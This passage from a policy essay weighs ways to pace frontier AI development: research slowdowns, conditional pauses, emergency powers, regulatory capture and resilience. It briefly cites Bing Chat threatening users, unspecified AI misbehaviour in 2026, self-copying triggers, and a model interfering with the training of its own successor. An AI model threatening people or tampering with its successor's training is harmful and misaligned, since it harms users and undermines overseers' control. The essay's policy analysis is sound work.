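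The first doubling may already have happened. In November 2026, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Five days later, the company announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

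This announcement did not trigger an automatic slowdown. A clear lead would have obliged Anthropic to delay, but it could hardly show one with OpenAI so close. In July, Anthropic had clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors kept overall progress steady.

The measures that companies have taken so far may postpone dangerous capabilities only briefly. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of the company's research continues. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that its makers think slightly understates the effect. It also excludes any safety gains the company makes during those weeks, which were the delay's stated purpose.

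The same forecasters expect a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. They estimate that if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research slows only a little because it continues with the previous model, which is nearly as good. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation.

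One remedy is to base the response on how capable the models will be by the time the measure is ready. In the example, a company whose progress had doubled twice would have to skip two rungs. That brings back many of the false alarms that a ladder is meant to make tolerable. The alternative is an early rung that slows research itself, so that later warnings leave more time. Anthropic seems to be moving towards this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company acknowledged in its October roadmap that rules on releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the pace of research.

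The more AI speeds up AI research, the more a rule that only older models may assist with it would slow that research. People who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen can therefore expect the rule to burden companies little, and can accept it much as they can accept an if-then commitment.

### Measures that do harm of their own

A ladder can also fail if people can start its measures easily but cannot end them. An expiry date does not always prevent this. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. US law makes such emergencies lapse each year unless the president renews them, but presidents were still renewing this one more than 45 years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but the president can veto that decision. A stronger rule for AI would let officials impose a restriction for, say, 60 days and require a vote by a different body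 to extend it.

Emergency powers over AI would also let a government punish a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project considers its risk limit the most vulnerable of its proposals to this, because a biased assessor can present a biased finding as a judgement call. A rule setting a fixed share of computing applies equally to every frontier company, and anyone with access to the records can see who broke it. This is a reason to use simple, uniform rules where officials can enforce a measure, even if a case-by-case assessment would fit the danger more closely.

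Restrictions can entrench large companies too. A rule that costs $20 million a year to comply with would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, and 20 percent at one with $100 million. Exempting small developers helps, and Anthropic recommends it. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But an exemption based on revenue can miss a small company with a very capable model, so whether a ladder's strongest rungs apply should depend on what a model can do.

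Large companies may also come to like the rules. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects that complicated safety arguments and heavy commercial pressure would lead to something close to regulatory capture, in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval.

An overreaction is most counterproductive when it blocks the work that would reduce the danger. Exempting safety research from a pause avoids this but creates a loophole. Requiring companies to publish their safety work also has a drawback, because they may avoid testing their newest methods if they would have to reveal them. The published research could then be about models that matter less. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving a small share of computing for safety research at first, such as 5 percent, and raising it towards 25 percent if the work proves useful.

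### Conditional pause, early stop or resilience

A ladder is based on the assumption that its strongest measures should wait for evidence. Defenders of conditional pauses gave reasons for waiting in a public debate in 2023. They proposed that regulators stop further development once a model did well enough on standard tests of dangerous ability, and let it resume when the developer showed that the danger would not arise. They argued that a later pause gives safety researchers more capable models to study. Clearer evidence should also persuade more people to support a long pause, and companies can accept the rule more easily because it does not make them give up anything they already do. An early pause may just lead to faster progress afterwards, because computers and ideas would accumulate in the meantime.

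Those who wanted an immediate stop replied that governments take years to negotiate a treaty. If a model will meet the condition for a pause in two years, and governments start talks only then, the pause will come too late. They added that an unconditional rule is simpler and harder to game.

Later events support parts of both positions. Evidence of misbehaviour in 2026 increased the willingness to slow down, as defenders of conditional pauses had predicted. But they also thought the risk of failing to pause would be tiny if the trigger were cautious enough. Anthropic relaxed its trigger for self-copying models a year after publishing it, even though that trigger was fairly cautious.

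Critics now also argue that waiting for signs of danger may leave too little time to stop. Westover compares waiting for dangerous models to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks that slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour is not enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the American lead allowed.

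Amodei opposes stopping AI development because he thinks that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is an if-then commitment without a stated trigger, and he could answer many of his critics by naming the evidence that would change his mind. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, since a country might resume in a worse position. He is more open to adjusting the speed of development, but warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody works out a good one soon.

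The disagreement depends largely on whether warnings will become clear while there is still time to act on them. If they will, a ladder avoids years of unnecessary delay. If clear warnings come too late, only an early stop works, and its supporters have to accept that they might be giving up a great deal over a false alarm. A ladder can partly address the second possibility by slowing research before the evidence is clear, but it cannot satisfy people who think the present evidence already justifies a halt.

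People also disagree about how much evidence governments need before taking any action. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence first can block the policies that would produce it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and disclose it selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. They want the first AI rules to focus on finding and studying risks, and list 15 goals for doing so.

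The researchers they criticise, led by Rishi Bommasani, had written that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. A ladder can accommodate both views by requiring reporting and independent testing before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, and reserving the high standard for halts and withdrawals. The two groups would still disagree about the rungs in between, such as a deployment hold, where the burden is substantial and the evidence is usually mixed.

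In a 2025 essay that treats AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue for putting the effort into resilience instead, making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents whichever model causes them. Governments could help hospitals and power companies fix their software, screen orders for dangerous DNA, and support more people who find and repair security flaws. They think attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands are hard to enforce and create single points of failure.

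Resilience has advantages over a ladder. It does not depend on predicting which model will be dangerous, it still helps if a foreign developer ignores every threshold, and most of it is worthwhile even if the warnings are false. But replacing old hospital software takes years, while an AI company can restrict a model in minutes. Better defences outside a company also do little to stop a model from interfering with the training of its own successor. Restricting access to a model can give defenders time to make repairs, so the two approaches partly complement each other, provided the defenders keep their own access.

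Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a way to prepare for failure that would also make companies' promises harder to abandon. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans with a public registry, stating what they would do in particular emergencies and what would trigger those actions. They could post a bond and forfeit it if they didn't follow their plan. An independent panel would choose the emergencies, and the registry would check for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies would have little reason to volunteer, because vague plans leave them freer to bargain. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or lighter regulation. A company that filed an ambitious plan would then have something to lose by rewriting it, and its rivals would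 know in advance whether it intended to stop.
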